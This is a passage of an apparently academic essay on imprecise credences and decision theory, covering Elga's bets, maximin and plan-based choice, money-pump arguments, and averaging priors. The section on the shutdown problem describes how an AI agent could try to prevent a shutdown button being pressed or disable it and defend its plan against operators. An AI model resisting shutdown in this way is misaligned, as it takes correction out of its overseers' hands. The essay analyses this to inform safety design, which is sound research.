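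These replies succeed against the claim that imprecise credences are always irrational. They also show a practical advantage of sharp credences. Chandler includes a proof that a sharp agent satisfies Elga's original principle. Such an agent accepts at least one bet without having to predict its own choices or remember its previous one, whereas an imprecise agent needs foresight to achieve the same result.

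### Agents that cannot predict their own bets

Mahtani doubts that imprecise agents have this foresight. Suppose someone offers you, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. You may waver and then buy it, but you could easily have refused with the same evidence and preferences. She compares this to being asked whether a jar of sweets holds at least 150, with the jar as the prize for a correct answer. You would give some answer, perhaps by tossing a coin, but neither you nor an onlooker could reliably have predicted it.

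Mahtani takes this instability to be typical of imprecise credences. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.5 would waver over buying a $1 ticket only at a price of exactly 50 cents, while an agent whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 would waver at any price between 10 and 80 cents. Bet B is equivalent to buying the ticket for 40 cents, which is inside that range, so an agent that has rejected bet A can't know in advance what it will do about bet B and therefore can't reason backward.

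She concludes that a good rule must leave betting unstable in ordinary cases and still count rejecting both of Elga's bets as irrational. The maximin defense doesn't meet the first requirement because it works only if the agent's choices are stable. She thinks the planning and sequence proposals can meet both requirements if their defenders can answer Elga's separate objections. She thinks Elga's own position has a drawback too. Nearly everyone's betting is unstable, so if rational people have sharp credences and bet accordingly, nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense.

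This account is persuasive for people, but it needn't apply to an artificial agent. Mahtani allows that someone might settle every open choice by a fixed rule, in which case their betting would be stable even though their credences were imprecise. A program that always picks the option with the highest lower expectation follows such a rule, so it can work out its response to bet B before it decides on bet A. An AI agent that settles open choices at random is closer to Mahtani's wavering bettor and would need some way to fix its later choice in advance.

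### Replies that excuse the agent

Other defenders of imprecise credences argue that an agent that rejects both bets may not be irrational, or that its irrationality wouldn't refute their view.

Moss compares imprecise credences to moral dilemmas. Someone torn between two duties may act on one today and, after reconsidering, on the other tomorrow. On her view, as Lennertz describes it, a person with imprecise credences can identify with one precise credence, and their imprecise credence doesn't dictate which one. If they identify with 0.8 when they reject bet A and with 0.1 when they reject bet B, they have changed their mind, and Moss thinks a genuine change of mind can make it reasonable to reject both bets. Mahtani accepts this point but says that the signs of a genuine change include a significant gap in time and evidence of mental effort, and that Elga's case has neither, because the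 second offer follows at once and the question is hardly worth agonizing over.

A different reply treats imprecision as a kind of vagueness. Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) builds a decision theory on supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. On this theory, a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise. Each member of an agent's credal set is one acceptable way of making "the agent's credence" precise.

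Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, applies the idea to the two bets. Under every member of the credal set, an agent that rejects both bets has made at least one mistake, but which rejection was the mistake depends on the member. If the probability of H is 0.1, the mistake was rejecting bet A, and accepting bet B afterward would only make things worse. If it is 0.8, rejecting bet A was right and the mistake was rejecting bet B. So it is definitely true that the agent has done something foolish, but there is no fact about which choice was foolish.

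Roberts can also answer the example of Sally by saying that rationality requires the same thing of her in both situations, although it is indeterminate what that is. He accepts the drawback that there is sometimes no definite answer about what an agent ought to do.

This seems to me the neatest reply to Elga's philosophical claim, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do when the second offer arrives. An agent that refuses both bets is still $5 poorer than it could have been, even if it changed its mind between them or neither refusal was definitely the mistake. A competitor or training process that responds only to results would treat it like any other agent that had missed the money.

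### When a missed profit becomes a pressure

An exploiter has no reason to offer both of Elga's bets, because it would lose $5 for certain if the agent accepted both and gain nothing if the agent rejected both. In practice, such a pair is more likely to come from two parties who disagree about H, one selling tickets at 40 cents on the dollar and the other buying them at 60. An imprecise agent that rejects both offers then falls behind any competitor that accepts both. The strength of this competitive pressure depends on how often these opportunities arise and how long they last.

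The maximin agent also needs less warning than Elga's example suggests. Suppose it thinks that bet B will be offered with probability q, whether or not H is true. If it accepts bet A, it will make $5 if bet B is offered and will otherwise hold only bet A, which has a lower expectation of −$5. The lower expectation of accepting bet A is therefore 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5. So the agent accepts bet A if it thinks bet B is more likely than not to be offered, and it misses the profit only if it didn't foresee that offer or thought it unlikely.

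Planning ahead is harder for an AI system that runs as many separate copies. If one copy is offered bet A and another is offered bet B, and neither knows about the other, each may reject its bet even though accepting both would have made the system $5. Copies that share one sharp credence would accept at least one of the bets without communicating. An imprecise system could also avoid rejecting both by pooling its offers before deciding, if the delay cost less than the profits it would otherwise miss.

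Paying to avoid information is a more serious weakness, because someone who knows whether the coin matches H can charge the maximin agent for silence, and can do so again whenever the agent is about to make a similar bet. This works only if the exploiter has the right kind of information and knows that the agent would rather not hear it. An agent that keeps its original bet whatever it hears has no reason to pay.

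In a 2023 paper on whether AI will avoid exploitation, the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the wider argument fails. He argued that even if we should expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that such systems will act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Elga's bets illustrate one gap in that argument. A maximin agent that looks ahead accepts both bets, as an agent with a sharp credence of 0.5 would, but it still has its full credal set and would refuse either bet if it were offered alone.

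## An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule

If an agent that keeps missing guaranteed profits can edit its own code, it can foresee the losses and change whatever causes them before a competitor takes advantage. It could replace its credal set with a single probability function. Or it could keep the set and switch to plan-based choice, which means choosing a whole plan at the start and carrying it out, instead of choosing afresh at each step.

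The most detailed debate about this kind of self-modification concerns incomplete preferences, where an agent cannot rank some pairs of outcomes. Only part of that debate applies to imprecise beliefs.

### The shared pizza

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings fits this behavior, but the agent need not lose anything by it. Wentworth suggests thinking of such an agent as a group of subagents that each maximize their own utility.

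He later changed his mind, crediting the counterargument to Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine that John and David share a pizza. People offer to swap it for other pizzas, and either John or David can veto a swap.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
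| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could gain by agreeing in advance to give up these two vetoes.

Suppose that half the time they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Removing the vetoes raises John's average from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

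If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, giving up his veto completely lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

They argue that a similar contract exists whenever a system prefers one outcome to another and cannot rank a third outcome against either. A system that can bind itself would keep signing such contracts until it maximized a single utility function.

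They also point out some weaknesses in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer or a training process fixes the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance, but it is odd for an agent acting alone. The argument also assumes John and David have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

### Thornley's reply

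The philosopher Elliott Thornley had already criticized arguments of this type in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Money-pump arguments describe a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it could have had. Thornley points out that their conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

In his comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley says that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one decision rule, under which the agent judges each trade separately and any subagent can veto it. He proposes another, the Caprice Rule, modeled on Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

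Suppose the agent holds mushroom and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the agent makes at least the first swap. It may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. Either way, it avoids the dominated sequence and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Wentworth replied that a real agent may plan without knowing which trades will be available. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain trade as a lottery. If the offer of pepperoni has a 50% chance of arriving and the agent would accept it with probability q, swapping mushroom for anchovy gives the agent pepperoni with probability 0.5q and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare that lottery with keeping the mushroom, and it makes a dominated choice only if it picks the option it ranks lower. An agent that doesn't foresee the offer may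 miss a better outcome, but it won't notice the loss and so won't be prompted to change its preferences.

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but only if some money pumps are more likely than others. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face a case where choosing mushroom forfeits a better mushroom pizza and a case where choosing anchovy forfeits a better anchovy pizza. If it chooses mushroom with probability p, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the mushroom case has a 60% chance, always choosing anchovy lowers the risk to 40%, but teaching the agent to look ahead would lower it to zero.

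The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness as a requirement of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects to making later choices depend on earlier ones. In a reply to Thornley, he argues that an agent that has passed up one option has no reason to reject a worse one later if nothing still available is better. Elga makes much the same objection with the example of Sally, who faces bet B with or without having rejected bet A.

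If Gustafsson is right, sticking to a plan may be irrational. But Thornley distinguishes the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that advanced AI agents will have them. A program can consult a record of its earlier choices even if doing so is irrational, and if this saves it money, the risk of losing money gives it no reason to stop.

### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen turns this defense into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if its decision rule never lets it accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. He assumes only that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, which doesn't require them to be complete or even transitive. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if any cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains no strict preference.

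Petersen's decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Strong Maximality, the agent eliminates every option that it ranks strictly below another, then any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent applies this test to whole plans and uses its earlier rankings to break ties among the remaining plans.

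He proves that the rule makes agents invulnerable under several methods of planning:

- An agent that picks its favorite plan and reconsiders at every step is safe if it knows what its choices will lead to. It is also safe under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that reasons backward from its last choice is safe even without that condition. Bradley's original rule does not guarantee this.
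- An agent that picks a plan and sticks to it is safe by construction.

Repeated choices might also gradually remove the gaps in an agent's preferences. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the structure of its choices, though he gives a conceptual argument for this rather than a proof. When unforeseen options appear, some gaps can close in practice, but he proves a limit. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare options within a class but never across classes, then its choice always stays open between at least as many options as there are classes.

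Wentworth objected, in the discussion below Petersen's post, that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't show what the agent will do next time. If the agent takes anchovy pizza when pepperoni is also available, an observer might infer that the two have equal utility and predict that the agent will always choose an improved anchovy pizza over pepperoni. But it may still choose pepperoni. Petersen is right that complete preferences don't predict the agent's next choice, but Wentworth's point still matters to anyone dealing with the agent while it carries out its plan.

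### What carries over to beliefs

Petersen works with precise beliefs throughout, so his theorems don't directly cover an agent with a credal set. But the basic protection against dominated sequences carries over, and the proof is short. Suppose plan g pays at least d more than plan f in every state, where d is greater than 0. Then:

Eₚ(g) ≥ Eₚ(f) + d, for every p in C

L(g) ≥ L(f) + d

So f isn't the best plan under any member of the credal set, and it doesn't have the highest lower expectation. If an agent applies either the permissive rule or the maximin rule to whole plans and then carries out the plan it chose, it never makes a sequence of choices that does worse than another available plan by a fixed amount in every state. In particular, it never rejects both of Elga's bets.

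Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies naturally to an agent with Bewley's inertia, which leaves its current position only if the move has a higher expected value under every member of its credal set. The members correspond to John and David in the argument. If one gives H a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.8, the agent rejects bet B because of the first and bet A because of the second. When both bets are certain to be offered, the agent can commit to accepting both, for an expected gain of $5 under each member. But the members may also differ on which bets will be offered, and then there may be no contract that is acceptable under all of them. The argument does not carry over to the maximin rule, because a maximin agent already ranks every pair of acts and has no gaps in its preferences to fill.

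Beliefs also differ from preferences because evidence can correct them. A long run of outcomes can rule out members of a credal set, but no discovery would show that John is wrong to like pepperoni. Learning also creates a problem for the maximin rule. New evidence can change which member is the worst case and so reverse the agent's ranking of its remaining options, whereas Petersen's results assume stable preferences.

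### One offer at a time

Elga's bets illustrate the effect of plan-based choice. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. The agent's credence in H is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8.

If both bets are certain to be offered, the maximin agent plans to accept both, as would a sharp agent with any credence between 0.4 and 0.6. If only one bet is offered, the maximin agent refuses it, because the lower expectation is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. A sharp agent would need a credence of at least 0.6 to refuse bet A and at most 0.4 to refuse bet B, so no single credence would lead it to refuse both.

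Now suppose a fair coin decides which bet the agent gets. If the probability of H is x, the plan "accept whichever comes" has an expected value of:

½(15 − 25x) + ½(25x − 10) = 2.50

The unknown x cancels out, so the plan's lower expectation is $2.50 and the agent no longer wants to refuse. The coin acts as a hedge because, whatever the probability of H, any expected loss on one bet is smaller than the expected gain on the other.

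But the agent must be able to keep to this plan. If the coin selects bet A, accepting it has a lower expectation of −$5, as before, and an agent that chooses afresh will refuse. An agent that foresees this gets nothing from the coin, and would therefore pay up to $2.50 to rewrite its decision rule so that it keeps to its plans. It didn't need this ability when both bets were certain to be offered, because holding bet A already gave it a reason to accept bet B.

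If the coin is biased, the agent can restore the balance by randomizing. Suppose bet A comes with probability 0.3 and bet B with probability 0.7. Accepting whichever comes has a lower expectation of −$1.50. But if the agent always accepts bet A and accepts bet B with probability 3/7, it takes each bet 30% of the time, and the lower expectation rises to 0.3 × $5 = $1.50. David did the same when he gave up his veto only a third of the time. Randomizing can't help if bet A is the only possible offer, because accepting a bad bet half the time is still worse than refusing it.

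The agent would go back to refusing the bets if an adversary chose which one to offer. Someone who knows whether H is true can offer bet A when it is true and bet B when it is false, so an agent that accepts whichever bet it is offered always loses $10. A sharp agent that knew about the adversary would also refuse.

The two agents differ when neither has evidence about how the other party picks the bet. A sharp agent with a credence of 0.5 in H, who considers the choice of bet unrelated to H, accepts either bet and expects to gain $2.50. The maximin agent's credal set may include a probability function on which bet B is certain to be offered and H has a probability of only 0.1. The lowest expected value of accepting whichever bet is offered, across the set, is then −$7.50 or less, so the agent refuses.

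### The least favorable prior

In each of these cases, the maximin agent acts as some sharp agent would. This is a consequence of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved for two-player games in 1928. For each probability function p, let V(p) be the most that a sharp agent with p could expect from any available plan. The member of the credal set with the lowest V(p) is the least favorable prior, p*. If the credal set is closed and convex, and the agent can choose from finitely many plans or randomize among them, the theorem gives:

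the maximum of L(f) over all plans f = the minimum of V(p) over all p in C = V(p*)

Let f* be the maximin plan. Its expected value under p* is at least L(f*), because L(f*) is the minimum expected value of f* over the credal set. It is also at most V(p*), because no plan does better than V(p*) under p*. L(f*) and V(p*) are equal by the theorem, so f* is one of the best plans for a sharp agent with the prior p*.

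The table applies this to the two bets. Some problems have a whole range of least favorable priors.

| What the agent expects | Maximin plan | Lower expectation | Least favorable credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | Accept both | $5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Only bet A | Refuse | $0 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Only bet B | Refuse | $0 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| One bet, chosen by a fair coin | Accept whichever comes | $2.50 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
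| Bet A with probability 0.3, otherwise bet B | Accept A; accept B with probability 3/7 | $1.50 | 0.4 |

The prior changes from row to row because it is the belief under which the agent has least to gain, and that depends on the available bets. An ordinary sharp credence in H would not change with the bets. Even the right prior may not identify the plan. In the last row, a sharp agent with a credence of 0.4 is indifferent to bet B. If it always accepted B, the lower expectation of its plan would be −$1.50.

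A single prior can fit all the agent's choices if we treat the offers as evidence about H. Suppose a sharp agent gives H a probability of 0.7 when offered only bet A, 0.3 when offered only bet B and 0.5 when offered both. It refuses either bet alone and accepts the pair, as the maximin agent does. An observer could therefore describe the maximin agent as a sharp agent that suspects a trap whenever only one bet is available. But the observer would have fitted this prior to the agent's choices, and the agent itself might have no such suspicion.

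### Soares's case against the maximin rule

Soares (2014) regards this kind of suspicion as a reason to reject the rule. *Knightian uncertainty* compares a maximin agent to Paranoid Perry, an agent with sharp credences who is certain that nature will resolve every ambiguity against him, however much evidence he gets to the contrary.

He also argues that the rule fails to make agents cautious. In his Game of Drawers, an agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open either the risky drawer or the safe one. In each box, the risky drawer has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of a large prize.

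| | Risky drawer, average value | Safe drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $3 | $2 |
| Box 2 | $5 | $10 |

If the agent's credence about the boxes runs from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value is $3 for the risky drawer and $2 for the safe drawer, so the maximin agent opens the risky drawer. It loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. A sharp agent that values money the same way opens the safe drawer if it gives box 2 a probability above 1/6.

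The example shows that an agent following the rule guards only against unknown odds and takes ordinary gambles freely. But a sharp agent sure that it faced box 1 would take the same gamble. Soares himself says that caution about large losses belongs in the utility function, and a maximin agent can have a cautious utility function too.

Another of Soares's examples concerns a tennis match that has already finished. He says that an agent whose credence that Anabel won runs from 0 to 1 will refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of its choice. That holds only if the agent cannot randomize. If it can, it can pick a player by tossing a fair coin, which gives it a one-half chance of winning the bet whoever won the match. A maximin agent that keeps to the result of the toss will therefore accept. Soares's objection does succeed if the bookmaker offers a bet on Anabel alone, because the agent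 would refuse that bet at any odds.

Soares's final challenge to the maximin agent is "Why ain't you rich?" He argues that an agent with sharp credences plays just as defensively when it has reason to suspect an adversary, and earns more when it doesn't. One commenter on the post agreed that the maximin rule is wrong but questioned his distinction between bets from con artists and bets from nature. If someone tosses a coin and looks at it, another person can have a credence of 0.5 in heads and still be unwise to let the tosser choose which side to bet on.

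So the answer to Soares's question depends on how well the sharp agent recognizes adversaries. Suppose it accepts every offer of bet A or bet B. It gains $2.50 on average when a fair coin picks the bet and loses $10 when an informed adversary does. If adversaries make more than 20% of the offers, it would do better to refuse every offer. A sharp agent that knew this would refuse, but one that thought the share was below 20% would keep accepting and losing money. The maximin agent avoids those losses by refusing any offer whose source it can't verify, but it gives up an average of $2.50 each time such an offer is honest.

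### Keeping plans or adopting one prior

When a maximin agent rewrites its decision rule, it judges each possible rewrite by that rewrite's lower expectation. Adopting a single prior and acting on it is one of the available plans, so it can't beat the best plan. It can match the best plan if the agent picks the least favorable prior for the problem and breaks ties correctly, but to do that, the agent must already have solved the problem.

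An agent that adopts a prior fixed in advance can do much worse. With a credence of 0.5, it would collect the $5 from the pair of bets and the $2.50 from the fair coin, but it would also accept bet A alone and bet B alone, whose lowest expected values across its credal set are −$5 and −$7.50. By its own standards, the agent would do better to keep its credal set and learn to stick to its plans, which would also stop it from paying to avoid information.

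The main advantage of a single prior is that it takes little computation to use. An agent that can accept or refuse each of ten offers has 1,024 combinations to choose from, and even more plans if it can respond to new information. When the stakes are small, a sharp agent can judge each offer separately. If the agent knows how often each bet comes, it can work out when this shortcut is profitable. Accepting every offer, as an agent with a credence of 0.5 would, has a positive lower expectation if between 37.5% and about 67% of the offers are bet A.

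A designer who controls a short-sighted agent may also prefer sharp behavior. If a fair coin picks the bets and the agent cannot keep a plan, the designer can earn an extra $2.50 per offer by making the agent accept every offer. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is most convincing in this case, because the designer does the planning while the agent does the trading. An agent that can plan for itself does not have this reason to give up its credal set.

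### The shutdown proposal

The debate about pizza began with a safety problem called the shutdown problem. In Thornley's version, as described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button will try to prevent the pressing.

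His solution relies on incomplete preferences. The agent should have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. Improving one of two outcomes with different shutdown times should not make the agent prefer it, so the agent never has a reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell were right about agents in general, a capable agent would eventually complete its preferences and lose this protection.

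Petersen's theorems remove one reason to expect that, because the agent can avoid dominated sequences without completing its preferences. But Wentworth worries that an agent that sticks to its plans might settle on one in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen answers that Thornley's proposal has further conditions, including one that makes the agent indifferent to shifting probability between different shutdown times. He acknowledges that he has not yet formally described an agent that meets all the conditions. Thorstad separately objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce a model's performance.

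Imprecise credences cannot replace the gaps in preference that Thornley needs. Suppose an agent prefers to keep running and is very unsure whether anyone will press the shutdown button. If every credence function in its credal set implies that disabling the button has no downside and makes shutdown less likely, then disabling it is better according to every credence function in the set.

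## Averaging a set of priors into one

An agent that wants a single prior can average the priors in its credal set. It weights each prior by the probability that this prior is the right one to use, then acts on the weighted average. Philosophers call the weights second-order probabilities because they are probabilities of probabilities.

The midpoint rule can produce prices that guarantee a loss, but a weighted average of probability functions is always a probability function. If the credal set is closed and convex, the average also belongs to the set, so averaging picks one of its members.

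### How the weights drop out

Let μ(p) be the weight on member p. For a set with finitely many members, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the average as:

p*(X) = Σ μ(p) p(X), summed over all p in C

This is the law of total probability, with the members of the set as the cases. An agent that maximizes expected utility values an act f by its expected value under each member, weighted by μ:

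Σ μ(p) Eₚ(f) = Σ μ(p) [ Σ p(s) f(s) ] = Σ p*(s) f(s)

The last step only changes the order of addition, and the result is the expected value of f under p*. The agent therefore needs only the average. Suppose its credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It could put all the weight on 0.45, split the weight equally between 0.1 and 0.8, or spread it evenly over the whole range. The average is 0.45 in each case, so the agent will pay up to $0.45 for a $1 ticket on H.

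The agent does learn differently under the three weightings. Suppose they describe its opinion about a coin's chance of heads, and the first toss lands heads. Its credence in heads on the second toss stays at 0.45 under the first weighting, but rises to about 0.72 under the second and about 0.54 under the third. Savage (1972) proves in *Foundations of Statistics* that earlier tosses are irrelevant to later ones only if all the weight is on one value. But the agent still doesn't need the credal set, because it can average the members' probabilities for whole sequences of tosses, and the resulting single function already determines what it will learn from the tosses.

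### Equal weights over what?

If nothing in the evidence favors one member over another, equal weights look like the neutral choice. But an agent can describe the same range in several ways. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1/9 in favor of H, and a probability of 0.8 to odds of 4. If the agent spreads its weight evenly over the odds, the average probability is:

1 − ln(5 ÷ 10/9) / (4 − 1/9) ≈ 0.61

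The table shows what this does to Elga's two bets when the agent judges each one by its expected value.

| Weight spread evenly over | Range | Average credence in H | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of H | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.45 | $3.75, accept | $1.25, accept |
| Odds in favor of H | 1/9 to 4 | 0.61 | −$0.33, refuse | $5.33, accept |
| Odds against H | 1/4 to 9 | 0.24 | $9.06, accept | −$4.06, refuse |

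The agent has the same credal set in every row, but the bets it takes depend on the choice of scale. Other weights could produce any average between 0.1 and 0.8.

The odds against H are 1 divided by the odds in favor, and science also has pairs of quantities related in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the speed at which ice falls through a cloud and the time it stays there, which describe essentially the same feature of the climate. Suppose the speed is between 1 and 3 units, so that the time to fall one unit of distance is between 1/3 and 1. Equal weights over the speed give a probability of 0.5 that the speed is above 2, but equal weights over the time give the same claim a probability of 0.25.

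Chandler turns this into an argument against sharp credences. He proposes that someone who suspends judgment about a quantity should treat equal intervals of its values alike, and should also suspend judgment about any other quantity that describes the same thing. No single probability function can do both for a quantity and its reciprocal, but the set of all probability functions can. The philosopher Jon Williamson, who favors sharp credences, replies that the choice of language is itself part of the evidence. That is plausible when, for example, a science has a settled reason to measure speed. But the onlooker watching toothpaste and jellyfish come out of a bag seems to have no reason to prefer probabilities to odds.

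### Where the weights come from

An agent needs weights to average its credal set, but evidence that doesn't single out one probability function may not single out weights either. *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hosni 2012) quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who thinks that calling a probability subjective doesn't solve this problem. If someone could reason their way to a probability, they could convince others by the same reasoning, and it would no longer be merely subjective. Without such reasoning, the probability's being subjective gives them no reason to choose it over another. The same argument applies to weights.

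The agent could admit that its weights are imprecise too, but then it needs weights for those weights, and so on. Savage considered using second-order probabilities to express the difference between probabilities people feel sure of and those they don't. He gave up the idea partly because an endless hierarchy seemed inescapable. His other reason, which he credits to Max Woodbury, was that the second-order probabilities would combine with the original ones into a single "composite" probability, which is what they were supposed to avoid. He thought that even an endless hierarchy would collapse in this way.

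For example, suppose the agent considers only the values 0.1 and 0.8 for H, and thinks the weight on 0.8 should be between 0.4 and 0.6. The average then runs from 0.38 to 0.52, which still leaves bet B undecided because the agent needs a credence above 0.4 to accept it. Now suppose the agent has equally good information about how to weigh 0.4 against 0.6. The average narrows to between about 0.44 and 0.46, and both bets are worth taking. With more levels of the same kind, the average converges on 0.45.

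But the range narrows only because the agent has information at every level. If the weight on 0.8 could be anything from 0 to 1, the average could still be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, even with the extra level.

The regress is also a problem for credal sets, whose endpoints can be as arbitrary as a sharp credence, as Carr argued. Williamson concludes that the agent should stop at the first step of this "uncertainty escalator" and use one probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. Someone calculating the tides, for example, must include the moon but can leave out Venus. On this view, a set of probability functions is worth the added complexity because it can represent suspended judgment, but going further to a set of sets usually isn't worth it.

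### Acting without a best guess

A defender of averaging can reply that an agent offered bet B must accept or refuse it. Hesitating amounts to refusing, so the agent may as well use its best guess.

This reply shows that the agent has to act, but not that it needs a number to do so. Under the permissive rule, it can accept bet B without setting a price for any other bet. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that having to name some number hardly gives someone a reason to name 0.8.

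Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who defends imprecise credences on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases his case on this kind of arbitrariness. He argues that many questions have numerous considerations on each side and too little evidence to justify any precise way of weighing them, so our credences about them should be imprecise. He thinks principles of indifference and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, are too weak to settle the weights. He doubts that unlimited computing power would clearly justify precise credences. He also denies that his view leads to general skepticism, because credences about everyday matters would be only slightly imprecise.

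Suppose a donor must decide whether to fund a campaign for a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might hand the lead to less careful developers. The donor values the campaign at 100 if it helps and −100 if it backfires, and their probability that it helps ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so its expected value ranges from −40 to 40. If the donor gives equal weight to every probability in that range, the average expected value is 0. If they give equal weight to every value of the odds that it helps, the average is about 11, and if they do the same with the odds that it backfires, it is about −11. A best guess of 11 therefore reflects the donor's choice of scale and almost nothing about the campaign.

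Averaging does have the advantage of letting the donor compare this campaign with every other use of the money. DiGiovanni would not accept that as a reason to average, because he holds that principles for forming beliefs should not rest on how well the beliefs perform. He also doesn't claim that imprecise credences lead to better results. His argument therefore counts against the idea that a better reasoner would see that it ought to average, but it leaves open whether competition or training would reward an agent for averaging anyway.

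Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, doesn't supply the missing weights. One participant in the forum discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* points out that the theorem implies only that a policy meeting its conditions is consistent with maximizing expected value under some distribution. It doesn't identify the distribution or guarantee that there is only one.

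### Weights that don't collapse

Even an agent that has precise weights need not average. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose that an agent ranks acts by:

V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ( Eₚ(u(f)) )

The utility function u describes the agent's attitude to known risks, and μ gives the weight it puts on each prior in the set. The new element is φ, an increasing function that the agent applies to the expected utility under each prior before averaging. If φ is a straight line, the agent behaves exactly like one with sharp credences given by the weighted average prior, p*. If φ is concave, the agent is ambiguity averse, because a loss in expected utility under one prior lowers the average more than an equal gain under another raises it.

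In their working paper, Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts for a venture's chance of success and gets different answers. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. But that estimate is much shakier than a 20% chance of winning a lottery with known odds, and the manager may want to treat it more cautiously.

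Suppose an agent offered Elga's bets puts half its weight on a probability of 0.1 and half on 0.8. Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 at 0.1 and −$5 at 0.8, and bet B has one of −$7.50 at 0.1 and $10 at 0.8. Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx) as the case where aversion to ambiguity is constant. A larger α means more aversion. The table shows the sure sum the agent would consider as good as each bet on its own.

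| α, per dollar | Bet A | Bet B | Accepts, if offered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (φ is a straight line) | $3.75 | $1.25 | Either |
| 0.1 | $0.33 | −$2.17 | Bet A only |
| 0.2 | −$1.68 | −$4.18 | Neither |
| 1 | −$4.31 | −$6.81 | Neither |
| No limit (maximin) | −$5.00 | −$7.50 | Neither |

At an α of 0.2, the agent refuses each bet when it is offered alone, which no agent with one fixed credence in H would do. But it would accept both bets on a coin whose chance of heads it knew to be 0.45. The agent is therefore not as-if sharp, even though it gives a precise weight to every prior in its set. As α grows, its choices approach those of the maximin rule. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) uses this convergence to show that an observer could infer the range of a strongly ambiguity-averse agent's beliefs quite accurately from its choices.

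The weights themselves are harder to observe. The original model assumes that the agent has preferences over bets on which probability function is correct, and nobody could settle such a bet for a one-off event like tomorrow's rain. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the model from preferences over more ordinary acts, with special attention to the case where the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) loosens the model further by letting the agent's weights and attitude to ambiguity vary with the level of utility at stake.

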